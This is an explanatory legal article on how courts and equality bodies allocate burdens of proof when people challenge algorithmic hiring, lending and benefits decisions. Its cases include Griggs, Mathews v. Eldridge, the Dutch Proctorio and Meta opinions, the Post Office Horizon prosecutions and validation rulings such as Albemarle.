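# Evidentiary standards for proving an AI-assisted decision process was sound

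## What has to be proved, by whom, and to what standard

Employers, lenders and public agencies use software to rank, score and refuse people. If one of those people goes to court or complains to a regulator, the organisation may have to prove that its decision process was sound. That process includes the tool, its data, the people who use it, and the checks and appeals around it. A process is sound if it was fit for the decision on the evidence available at the time, though it can still produce some wrong decisions. Courts developed most of the rules in cases about pencil-and-paper tests and medical questionnaires, and now apply them to algorithms.

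Suppose a screening tool rejects a warehouse worker who applied for a job as shift supervisor, a lender's credit model refuses a man a personal loan, and a state agency's software cuts a disabled woman's hours of home care. A judge will rarely decide whether the software was wrong. The worker's lawyers will look for a gap in pass rates between groups and call on the employer to justify the test. The borrower's best claim may be that the lender gave him no accurate reason for the refusal. The woman receiving home care can argue that the agency owed her a warning and a chance to reply before it cut her hours. The worker and the borrower have no such claim, because the constitutional guarantee of due process applies to governments and not to private firms.

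The claimant usually starts with the burden of proof, which is the duty to prove a point or lose on it. In most civil cases, the standard of proof is that the point is more likely true than not.

### Negligence

A claimant in negligence must prove, to the ordinary civil standard, that the organisation owed her a duty, that it failed to take the care a reasonable organisation would take in the circumstances, and that this failure caused her loss. The judge looks at the organisation's conduct, so a firm that tested its tool and monitored it in use can win even though the tool made a harmful mistake. Common-law courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss when the parties are strangers, so negligence suits a patient whom a triage tool wrongly sends home better than it suits any of the three people above.

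### Disparate impact

Disparate impact, which European lawyers call indirect discrimination, means a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group and lacks an adequate justification. It entered US law in 1971 with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a case about a North Carolina power station with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other departments. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (the federal ban on employment discrimination) took effect, Duke Power added two aptitude tests to the high school diploma it required of new employees outside that department. The pass marks would have screened out about half of all high school graduates. In the state's 1960 census, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school.

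The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the employer had the burden of showing that a requirement has "a manifest relationship to the employment in question". Duke Power had little evidence of this. It had adopted both requirements without meaningful study, on what a vice-president testified was a general judgment that they would improve the workforce. White employees without diplomas had continued to perform well and had won promotions roughly in proportion to their numbers. Later cases and federal guidelines set out what kind of study would have been enough.

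Congress wrote the burdens into Title VII in 1991, two years after the Supreme Court, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, had left the burden of persuasion with the claimant throughout. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, a case now runs as follows:

1. The claimant demonstrates that a particular employment practice causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer demonstrates that the practice relates to the particular job and is "consistent with business necessity", or else that it does not cause the disparity.
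3. If the employer justifies the practice, the claimant can still win by demonstrating a less discriminatory alternative (another method that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity) which the employer refuses to adopt.

Congress defined "demonstrates" as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion. The party that bears the burden at a given stage must therefore convince the court, and producing some evidence is not enough.

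The claimant normally has to identify the specific practice that causes the harm. If she can show that the elements of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. An applicant facing a model that blends hundreds of inputs into one score has a good argument for that exception, but she has to prove that it applies. Some courts and legislatures have made this easier where the system is opaque. The court looks first at outcomes across groups, then at the justification for the practice. Whether the applicant herself would have made a good supervisor matters mainly later, when the court decides her remedy.

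The US government now disputes how heavy the employer's burden is. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that selection tests are presumptively job-related and that an employer need show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The claimant would have to plead specific facts on causation from the outset and prove that an alternative practice would be equally effective, taking cost into account. The office argued that liability for disparities pushes employers towards quotas, and cited New Haven, which threw out a fire department promotion exam on which white candidates had done better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination, because the city had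 no strong basis in evidence for thinking that the exam exposed it to liability.

The Supreme Court gave this worry some support in a 2015 housing case, when it warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity might raise "serious constitutional questions". But the proposed remedy fits poorly with the statute, because a presumption that tests are job-related would return to claimants much of the burden that Congress moved to employers in 1991. The phrase "equally effective" comes from a 1988 opinion that only four justices joined. *Wards Cove* repeated it, but Congress tied the meaning of an alternative practice to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision.

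No court has to follow the opinion. It binds only the EEOC, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a note from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, and private claims survive, according to Zheliabovskii (2026) in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. Two other developments could matter more. The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. And in October 2026 the Supreme Court took up a dispute over admissions to four Maryland middle schools. The justices will consider whether people who say a race-neutral policy targeted them must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination, according to Balingit (2026) in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*. Intentional discrimination is a different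 legal claim from disparate impact, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* describes possible consequences for employment.

The claims open to the refused borrower depend largely on the kind of loan. Regulation B, the federal rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised disparate impact as an "effects test" since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's critical commentary, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test with effect from 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes it as unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading of the Act. Mortgage applicants can still use the Fair Housing Act, and state laws remain in force, according to Consumer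 Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). To claim disparate impact, the man who wanted an unsecured personal loan must rely on a state law or persuade a court that the Bureau is wrong.

### Procedural due process

The leading case on what procedure a government must follow before it takes something away from a person concerns disability benefits. In 1972 a state agency sent Eldridge a questionnaire, obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and sent him a letter explaining why it thought his disability had ended. He disputed this in writing, but the agency stopped his benefits. He sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing first.

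The lower courts agreed with him and the Supreme Court did not. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, told judges to weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedures will take that interest away wrongly, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

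Eldridge would receive full back payments if he won his appeal, so his interest was in an uninterrupted income while he appealed. The appeal could take more than a year, but disability benefits were not based on financial need, unlike the welfare payments for which the Court had required a prior hearing in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). On the risk of error, Powell reasoned that disability decisions usually depend on written reports by medical specialists, so a hearing would add little. Recipients could already see their files and reply in writing.

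Eldridge bore the burden of proving, with medical evidence, that he was still disabled. The constitutional question has no comparable standard of proof. The judge weighs the factors, and whoever attacks the procedure has to persuade the judge that it falls short. The judge assesses the process, and Powell wrote that the risk of error counts "as applied to the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". One bad result therefore proves little compared with an error rate across all recipients, which is direct evidence. In the case of the woman whose care hours fell, the agency may be able to show that its software seldom errs, or she may be able to show that one faulty formula cut the hours of thousands of people. She can also point out that Powell relied on doctors who had personally examined the recipient, whereas a formula does not examine her.

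### Arbitrariness, and duties to explain

Judicial review for arbitrariness is also available only against public bodies. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a court sets aside a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary, capricious, [or] an abuse of discretion"; state and English courts have their own versions. The challenger bears the burden, and the standard is deferential. The judge reads the record the agency had when it decided, and checks that the agency considered the relevant factors and explained how the facts led to its choice. Courts will usually uphold a debatable decision if the agency gave good reasons for it, but they can set aside even a defensible decision if the agency gave none. When a court sets a decision aside, it ordinarily sends the matter back for a fresh decision, which may be the same as the first.

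Duties to explain put more of the burden on the organisation. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that decides how to use personal data must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation's principles, and people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific reasons or notice of the right to them. None of the changes to Regulation B that Greenberg Traurig lists concerns these notices. The applicant does not have to prove a disparity or carelessness, only that the notice was missing, vague or wrong. Whether the lender complies therefore depends on its explanation and not on the quality of its model.

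### Four claims about one tool

Suppose the warehouse worker applied to Calder Freight, an invented company that rents a screening tool from a software developer. The tool compares each applicant's CV and questionnaire answers with those of past supervisors whom managers rated highly, and gives a score out of 100. Recruiters open only the files that score 60 or more. Last year 6,000 men and 4,000 women applied, and the tool passed 3,000 of the men (50%) and 1,400 of the women (35%). The worker scored 57.

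When she complains, Calder replies that its tool works. That could mean the tool is valid, i.e. its scores predict how well people do the supervisor's job. A study comparing hired supervisors' scores with their later performance could support this.

Soundness could also mean that the outcomes are lawful across groups. The study helps here too, as evidence that the tool is job-related, but a valid tool can still be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative is available. That alternative might be the same questionnaire without a section that adds little to the prediction and on which women score lower.

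Calder may instead mean that its decision about this worker was correct and that it explained the decision to her. No validation study can establish that, because the tool may predict well across thousands of applicants and still have misclassified her two years caring for a parent as unemployment.

Calder may also mean that it supervised the tool. In that case it has to show that somebody checked the tool before use, watched the pass rates and had the authority to overrule it. Supervision and validity are separate questions, because a company can diligently supervise a worthless tool or run a valid one with nobody in charge.

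Disparate impact cases depend on whether the process is valid and how its outcomes differ across groups. Duties to explain concern the individual decision, and negligence mostly concerns supervision. Evidence for one claim can therefore be useless for another. Duke Power paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted a high school education. Burger accepted this as a sign of good intent, but it did not show that the tests measured ability to do the job.

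Calder's developer may also become a defendant. In a real case in California, Derek Mobley alleges that screening tools made by the software company Workday discriminated against him and other applicants by race, age and disability. In 2024 Judge Lin dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, which would make it their agent, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. She later allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of similar applicants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In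 Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In July she refused Workday an early appeal, according to the docket notes in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. None of these rulings decided whether the tools discriminate.

### How much weight a source carries

A judge who denies a motion to dismiss has weighed no evidence, but commentary often presents such rulings as findings against AI hiring. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, describes the motion as a legal "So what?" because the defendant argues that the claimant would have no case even if everything in the complaint were true. The table ranks sources by how firmly they settle a legal point, strongest first.

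| Source | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Final judgment | A court has weighed the evidence and decided the case |
| Summary judgment | A judge has decided without a trial, because the evidence leaves no real dispute of fact |
| Refusal to dismiss | The claim could succeed if the allegations prove true |
| Discovery order | One side must hand over documents or data; their quality remains open |
| Settlement | The parties have agreed terms, usually without admitting anything |
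| Regulator's finding | Officials have investigated and reached a conclusion that a court may overturn |
| Non-binding opinion | Lawyers or officials have argued for a reading of the law |
| Allegation | One party has made an assertion |

The ranking can mislead on questions of fact. A regulator whose staff have examined a tool may know far more about it than a judge who has read only the complaint. A regulator's formal decision can also bind the company that receives it.

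The record is also a skewed sample of disputes. A rejected applicant may never learn that a tool scored her. An employer with damning documents has a strong reason to settle before a judge reads them, and the settlement may keep its validation study secret. Where the employer's evidence is strong, the claimant's lawyer may drop the case. The cases that reach judgment therefore tend to be close ones, and many published rulings come from early stages, before anyone has tested the evidence. The small number of judgments against algorithmic tools is thus weak evidence that the tools are sound, and the known failures can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

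Regulators also choose which cases to bring. The EEOC receives tens of thousands of discrimination charges a year, but it filed about 97 lawsuits on the merits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to the employment law firm Littler (2026). Its choices also change with politics. The agency cited its own guidance on algorithms in hiring when it backed Mobley against Workday's attempt to have the case dismissed, but it later deleted that guidance, as Bloomberg Government notes. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, which leaves the testing of tools like Calder's largely to private claimants and the states.

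## Presumptions and burden shifts when a system is opaque

The warehouse worker who scored 57 knows only that Calder Freight turned her down. She cannot see the pass mark, the other applicants' scores or the weight the tool gave to the gap in her CV. If the developer keeps its model secret, Calder may know little more than she does. Even the experts who built a system may not know how it will behave on new data, according to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025). A prejudiced manager sometimes reveals his bias in an interview, but *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) describes discrimination by algorithms as largely invisible to the people it harms.

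If the worker had to prove how the tool treated her, she would usually lose. American courts deal with this mainly through discovery orders. These help a claimant who has survived a motion to dismiss and can pay an expert, although companies withhold some bias tests as privileged legal communications. Courts in continental Europe generally order much less disclosure. Under EU equality law, once the claimant has presented facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove that there was none. English criminal courts, by contrast, start by presuming that the computer worked.

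### Danfoss and Meister

The European rule comes from a 1989 EU Court of Justice ruling on pay at Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer. Danfoss paid everyone in a wage group the same basic wage, plus individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility, training and seniority. Employees knew what they earned but could not tell how the company had calculated it. Their union found in a sample of 157 workers that men earned on average 6.85% more than women. The court ruled that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that its practice does not discriminate. The court reasoned that employees would otherwise have no effective way to enforce equal pay.

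*Meister* (2012) involved no statistics. A German company had twice rejected Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, for a software job without interviewing her, and it refused to tell her whom it had hired or why. The Court held that she had no right to the successful candidate's file, but that a national judge could count the company's refusal to give any information among the facts that raise a presumption of discrimination. The German Federal Labour Court dismissed her claim the following year because her evidence as a whole was insufficient.

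*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) puts the rule more strongly, treating a refusal to supply information as a possible ground for the presumption in itself. Meister lost her own case, which supports a narrower reading in which silence adds weight to other evidence. In a Dutch case, a bicycle repairer refused to lend a Black woman a replacement bike for no clear reason, gave shifting explanations afterwards and would not reveal his lending conditions. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, found this combination enough for a presumption, according to its *Evaluatie gelijkebehandelingswetgeving 2017-2022*.

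Van Schadewijk (2024), in *Collectief procederen tegen algoritmische discriminatie*, describes two ways a claimant can establish a presumption of discrimination by an algorithm. One is to find out which variables the system uses and connect one of them with a protected group. An Italian union did this against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system penalised riders for cancelling shifts whatever their reason. In 2020 a court in Bologna accepted that this could disadvantage riders who were on strike, and therefore union members, whom Italian law protects. The union did not have to measure the effect, and Deliveroo failed to rebut the presumption.

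When nobody can recover the variables, the claimant can instead point to several people from the protected group who lost out, and to the organisation's refusal or inability to explain why. The organisation can respond by pointing to others in the group who came to no harm. If it succeeds, the burden returns to the claimant, who still cannot see inside the system and has probably run out of evidence.

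The Dutch statute requires the organisation to "prove" that it did not break the law. But Van Schadewijk reports general agreement among Dutch lawyers that the organisation need only establish facts that cast serious doubt on the presumption. It can therefore win without showing that its system is free of bias.

### A student's face and a university's logs

Robin Pocornie was a master's student in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam during the pandemic, when the university held most exams online. It used Proctorio, a program that watches candidates through their webcams and checked that a face was present before students could see the questions. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), which carries the Institute's press release, Pocornie said that she often got messages such as "face not found" or "room too dark",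 and that the software repeatedly shut her out during an exam, forcing her to log in again. She suspected that her dark skin was the cause, which the university denied.

In December 2022 the Institute issued an interim opinion in her favour. Both sides agreed that Proctorio had sometimes inconvenienced her, and academic research showed that face detection generally performs worse on people with darker skin. Because she had no effective opportunity to examine the software herself, the Institute followed the EU Court in letting her rely on this general research. Together, the research and the agreed facts raised a presumption of discrimination. This was the first time anyone had established such a presumption about an algorithm before the Institute.

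The university had offered as evidence a denial of discrimination from Proctorio's maker and an outside study that the maker had commissioned. The maker said the study found no sign of discrimination. The Institute gave this no weight because the study was not public and nobody could examine it. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van der Laan* (2022) records that the education minister had already told parliament that the university was relying on a confidential study from the maker. The Institute could not judge who had taken part, how the researchers had varied the lighting or what they had counted as a failure, and it did not find that the study was wrong.

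The university had also checked its own login records and concluded that Pocornie had not had exceptional trouble. The Institute found these data incomplete because they did not properly compare her with other students. The university had not supplied the other students' average login time, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022), and had ten weeks to provide better evidence.

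The university did so with a fuller analysis of the logs, and on 17 October 2023 it won the main point in opinion 2023-111. The analysis showed that Pocornie did not have significantly more problems than others sitting the same exam. During one exam her identity check took longer and she had to restart. The Institute attributed this to causes unrelated to skin colour, "such as a poor internet connection or wearing glasses" (opinion quoted in Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’*). It added that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations. According to Erasmus Magazine, it did not fault the university for failing to screen the software beforehand.

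The logs compared one student with her fellow candidates, so they bear on whether she was worse off. They do not show whether Proctorio fails more often on dark faces, which was the question that made the case famous. Answering it would take a test on many people of different skin tones in the same light. There is also reason to discount the logs. According to *Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies*, Pocornie sat her exams with a bright light shining in her face so that the software would recognise her. A student who has found a workaround will log in at about normal speed, and the records will not show the difficulty it caused her.

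Naomi Appelman of the Racism and Technology Center, which supported the complaint, told Times Higher Education that the case shows how hard it is to prove that an algorithm discriminates. Her point is fair, but the burden shift did lead the university to produce a comparison it had not made before.

The challenge to the software failed, but the university lost on a separate point. It had taken seven months to deal with Pocornie's complaint, and the Institute found that this delay was itself discriminatory, Erasmus Magazine reports. Under Dutch equality law, careless handling of a discrimination complaint is unlawful whether or not the complaint is justified. In VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), the university apologised and promised to review its procedures.

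Neither opinion binds a court, and the Institute cannot fine anyone or award damages. However, the Dutch Supreme Court requires judges to give sound reasons for departing from the Institute's opinions. According to the Institute's evaluation, about 74% of adverse findings lead the losing party to take some measure, though the effect is sometimes limited.

### Meta's job advertisements

In opinion 2025-17, issued on 18 February 2025, the same Institute reached the opposite result. The campaign group Global Witness had placed real job advertisements on Facebook in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa in 2022 and 2023, and used the platform's Ad Manager to see who was shown them. Across these countries, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws'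 *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Because these figures are pooled, they are weak evidence of how large the gap was for Dutch users alone.

The design isolates the step in which Meta's algorithm decides which users see each advertisement. Meta says that it does not let employers target job advertisements by gender, and if no employer did, the skew must have arisen at that step. Meta had already changed how it delivers housing advertisements under a US settlement. The Dutch foundation Bureau Clara Wichmann took the results to the Institute. A woman whom Facebook never shows an advertisement for a mechanic's job has no rejection to complain about, but the foundation did not need a rejected applicant because Dutch law allows an organisation to complain on behalf of the people whose interests it represents.

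Meta acknowledged that its algorithm could use data on gender, and it did not refute the argument that this could promote stereotypes. The algorithm learns from what users click on, so if fewer women have clicked on advertisements for mechanics, fewer women will be shown the next one. The Institute held that Meta should have monitored the algorithm and adjusted it to prevent this, as Dotto (2025) reported for CNN. Meta had failed to show that its system did not discriminate, and the Institute found prohibited indirect discrimination by gender.

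Meta had a harder case to answer than the university. Pocornie's presumption rested on general research and a few bad logins, so a comparison with her classmates could undermine it. Global Witness had measured the outcome on Meta's platform, using Meta's figures. To rebut that, Meta would have needed delivery data that contradicted the test or a justification for the gap. General assurances about its advertising policies covered what employers could do but did not explain the algorithm.

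### The English presumption that computers work

In England, the presumption works against a person accused on the strength of a computer record. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on such a record had to show, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It considered the test burdensome and not very useful, partly because it believed that most computer errors are either obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. After the repeal, courts fell back on the common-law presumption that machines work properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

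That presumption looks harmless for a set of scales, which either side can test with a known weight. It had disastrous results with Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu ran for the Post Office. When Horizon showed shortfalls at local branches, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmasters who ran them or prosecuted them for theft and false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon. Its errors were not obvious or caused by bad typing, and a false shortfall looked just like a theft.

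In principle the presumption is weak, because once a defendant raises real evidence of a fault, the prosecution must prove that the system was reliable. But the evidence of faults was in Fujitsu's error records, which sub-postmasters did not have. Lee Castleton, whom the Post Office sued in the civil courts, had called its helpline 91 times. In 2007 a High Court judge held that, because he had signed the branch accounts, he had to prove that they were wrong. He had no lawyer and could not prove it, and the judgment and costs bankrupted him.

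About 550 sub-postmasters obtained the technical records through a civil action. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled, after hearing expert evidence from both sides, that the early version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust" and that bugs had caused shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on an unreliable system as a certain loss and leaving the accused to explain it. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

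The presumption was not solely to blame, since the Post Office also failed to disclose what it knew. But it lets prosecutors skip the error log they would have to examine if they had to prove that a system works. The barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists have proposed that anyone relying on a complex system should first disclose its known bugs. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on software-generated evidence in criminal cases, excluding everyday material such as text messages. The call did not change the presumption, and at that stage ministers had not committed to a replacement.

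### The new product liability rules

The EU combines disclosure and presumption in its rules on defective products. Directive 2024/2853 covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product. Claims about older products stay under the 1985 rules. Liability is strict, so the developer's care is no defence, and the test is whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

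A patient who is injured because a triage tool wrongly sent her home must prove that the tool was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees the material. The judge can also require the developer to present the evidence in a form she can understand, so a large volume of raw logs may not be enough.

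Article 10 then eases her burden of proof. The court presumes that the tool was defective in any of these cases:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered;
- the patient shows that the tool broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- she shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after full disclosure, and the patient shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The recitals, which guide interpretation, give machine learning as an example of such complexity and state that the patient need not explain the inner workings of an AI system. The developer can rebut all of these presumptions.

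However, the directive does not help the warehouse worker, the refused borrower or the woman whose care hours fell. It compensates for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but purely financial loss or discrimination alone does not create liability under it.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with such losses. The European Commission put it forward in 2022 for claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, and would have presumed a breach of the duty of care if a defendant refused. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's ordinary rules of proof therefore still apply to negligence claims over AI, and the worker must rely on equality law and data protection law.

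### Whether a burden shift punishes secrecy

Critics can object that these rules penalise organisations for being opaque even when they have done nothing wrong. A university might choose its exam software carefully and still lose because the vendor will not publish a study. It may also have good reasons to withhold evidence, since detailed documentation could help students cheat and login records contain other students' personal data. Some models are hard even for experts to explain. A careless organisation with tidy records could win, so on this view the presumption measures how well an organisation keeps files.

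Secrecy alone was not enough for Meister to win, and Pocornie needed research findings and agreed facts before the university had to answer. The university then rebutted the presumption with login times, without disclosing Proctorio's code or persuading its maker to publish anything. A defendant can also give the judge confidential material under restrictions, and if it declines to, it has less reason to object to a presumption.

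Most of these claims, including indirect discrimination and product liability, also do not depend on fault, so a presumption about a tool's effect or a product's safety does not accuse anyone of carelessness. The objection has more force against the abandoned AI Liability Directive, under which a court would have inferred a breach of duty from a failure to disclose, but only if the defendant had defied a court order.

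Leaving the burden on the claimant can also do harm, and in the Horizon cases it harmed people who could not read the system's records. Official investigators can also struggle to obtain data. When the Netherlands Institute used its legal powers to demand data from the tax authority's benefits office, the office treated cooperation as voluntary and invoked official secrecy, according to the Institute's evaluation. The data it eventually received showed that a harsh enforcement policy had affected people of foreign origin more often. The Institute treated this as grounds for a presumption and left the authority to rebut it in the individual cases.

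The Institute warns in its evaluation that if judges relaxed the test much further, a person's feeling of having suffered discrimination could count as a fact, and the prohibition would lose its force. The objection also remains strong for a small employer that rents a tool from a large developer and cannot make the developer release data. Calder Freight is in that position once the worker complains, but before it signs the contract it can insist on access to scores and pass rates, and rent a different tool if the developer refuses.

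## Validation: evidence that a tool measures what it decides

Calder Freight rents its screening tool, so it should first ask the developer for a validation study. American judges have examined such studies for half a century, nearly always for written hiring and promotion tests, and their rulings are the best guide to how a judge would assess Calder's.

### Criterion, content and construct validity

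In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which set out the evidence an employer needs when a selection method disadvantages people of one race, sex or ethnic group. The guidelines recognise criterion, content and construct validity.

A study of criterion validity compares people's scores with a measure of their job performance, called the criterion. The employer can test applicants and later measure their performance, or test current employees whose performance it already knows. The guidelines normally ask for a correlation that is statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that one at least this strong would appear less than one time in twenty if scores and performance were unrelated. This is harder for a small employer to show than for one with a large dataset, because the required correlation shrinks as the sample grows. With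 50 supervisors, the correlation has to reach about 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 5,000 it has to reach only about 0.03, and a correlation that weak accounts for about a tenth of one percent of the differences in performance. The guidelines therefore call for close review when a large study finds a weak correlation and the test causes a large disparity.

A test has content validity if it is a fair sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist. Under the guidelines, employers cannot use this kind of evidence to support tests of intelligence, personality or leadership, because these are general traits rather than samples of work. To establish construct validity, an employer must show that the test measures an underlying characteristic, such as patience, and that people with more of it do the job better. This takes a long series of studies, according to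 the guidelines, and employers rarely attempt it.

Calder's developer would have to argue criterion validity, since a gap in a CV is not a sample of a supervisor's work. The guidelines do not accept sales brochures, testimonials or the number of companies that use the tool as substitutes for evidence.

The guidelines may not last much longer. In its June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged that they were "still in effect today" but concluded that their validation requirements were unlawful because Title VII requires less of employers. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then removed references to them from the rules on federal hiring but kept the requirement that employment practices be based on sound job analysis. That change took effect on 31 July and has limited practical impact on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References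 From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC's proposal to rescind the guidelines altogether matters more to private employers, but the July agenda that lists it only states the agency's intent and doesn't change the law, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). A lawyer quoted by Zheliabovskii says courts still cite the guidelines as the standard approach.

Rescission would not undo the court decisions or lift the employer's burden under Title VII, but an employer could more easily argue that something short of a formal study is enough.

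### The paper mill's study

The Albemarle Paper Company required applicants for skilled jobs at its mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, to pass two tests of general ability. Four months before a discrimination trial, it hired an industrial psychologist to validate the tests. He spent half a day at the mill and designed a study that plant officials carried out without him. Supervisors chose the better worker in each pair of employees, and the study compared the resulting rankings with the test scores of 105 people. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's later account, the trial judge accepted that the tests "have been proven to be job related".

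Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), an employer must show by professionally acceptable methods that a test is "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of work behavior". The justices found the mill's study defective in four ways:

- The results were a patchwork. One test had a significant correlation with the rankings in only three of eight lines of work, and two supposedly interchangeable versions of the other test gave conflicting results in several job groups.
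- Nobody could tell what the supervisors had in mind when they ranked people.
- Most of the employees studied held jobs near the top of their line of work, but the company used the tests to choose people for jobs lower down.
- All of them were experienced white workers, whereas applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and in many cases not white.

The justices added that courts should examine with great care any study an interested party runs on the eve of a trial. The Court sent the case back to the trial judge instead of banning the tests, because the company had since changed how it used them, nobody had clarified the standard of proof before, and the guidelines of the time allowed an employer to keep a test provisionally while it ran a new study. The ruling establishes that this study was not good enough but leaves open whether a better one could have justified the tests.

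Half a century later, the point about supervisors' rankings is the most awkward for Calder. Its tool learned from past supervisors whom managers rated highly. If the managers marked people down for leaving at five to collect their children, the tool may have learned to do the same, and a study that uses those ratings as its criterion will make the tool appear to work.

### Police, teachers and firefighters in New York

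Employers who test skills directly usually rely on content validity. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, set out how to judge it in *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* (1980), a challenge to an entrance exam for the New York police. Judge Newman's opinion has five requirements:

1. The test makers carried out a suitable job analysis, i.e. a study of what people in the job actually do.
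2. They used reasonable competence in constructing the test.
3. The content of the test relates to the content of the job.
4. The content of the test is representative of the content of the job.
5. The scoring system usefully selects the applicants who can do the job better.

The exam measured the ability to remember details, fill in forms and apply general rules to particular facts. Newman thought the guidelines drew too sharp a line between skills and traits, and he was willing to accept content evidence for abilities like these. The city lost mainly because of how it used the scores. It hired in strict order of marks although most of those who passed were within a few points of one another, and it had no good evidence that its pass mark separated competent officers from the rest. An exam can therefore be good enough to screen out weak candidates but not precise enough to rank the others.

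Judge Kimba Wood applied these requirements to New York's tests for teachers in the *Gulino* litigation. In 2012, and again in June 2015 for a later version, she ruled that employers could not justify the state's Liberal Arts and Sciences Test, which Black and Latino candidates failed more often than white candidates. Its makers had assumed that every teacher should understand the liberal arts, without first establishing what teachers do. The defendant, New York City's school board, had used the test because state law required it. By 2023 the city expected to pay rejected teachers about $1.8 billion.

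In August 2015 Wood upheld a newer state test of teachers' reading and writing, although the gap in pass rates was still wide, with 64% of white candidates passing at the first attempt, compared with 46% of Latino and 41% of Black candidates. By then the state had adopted written teaching standards and a curriculum that described the literacy skills teachers needed, and the test makers had worked from those documents. Wood accepted the documents as evidence of what the job involves. This was fairly generous, since official standards set out what the state wants teachers to do and are weaker evidence that a person with a low score teaches badly. The state dropped the test in 2017.

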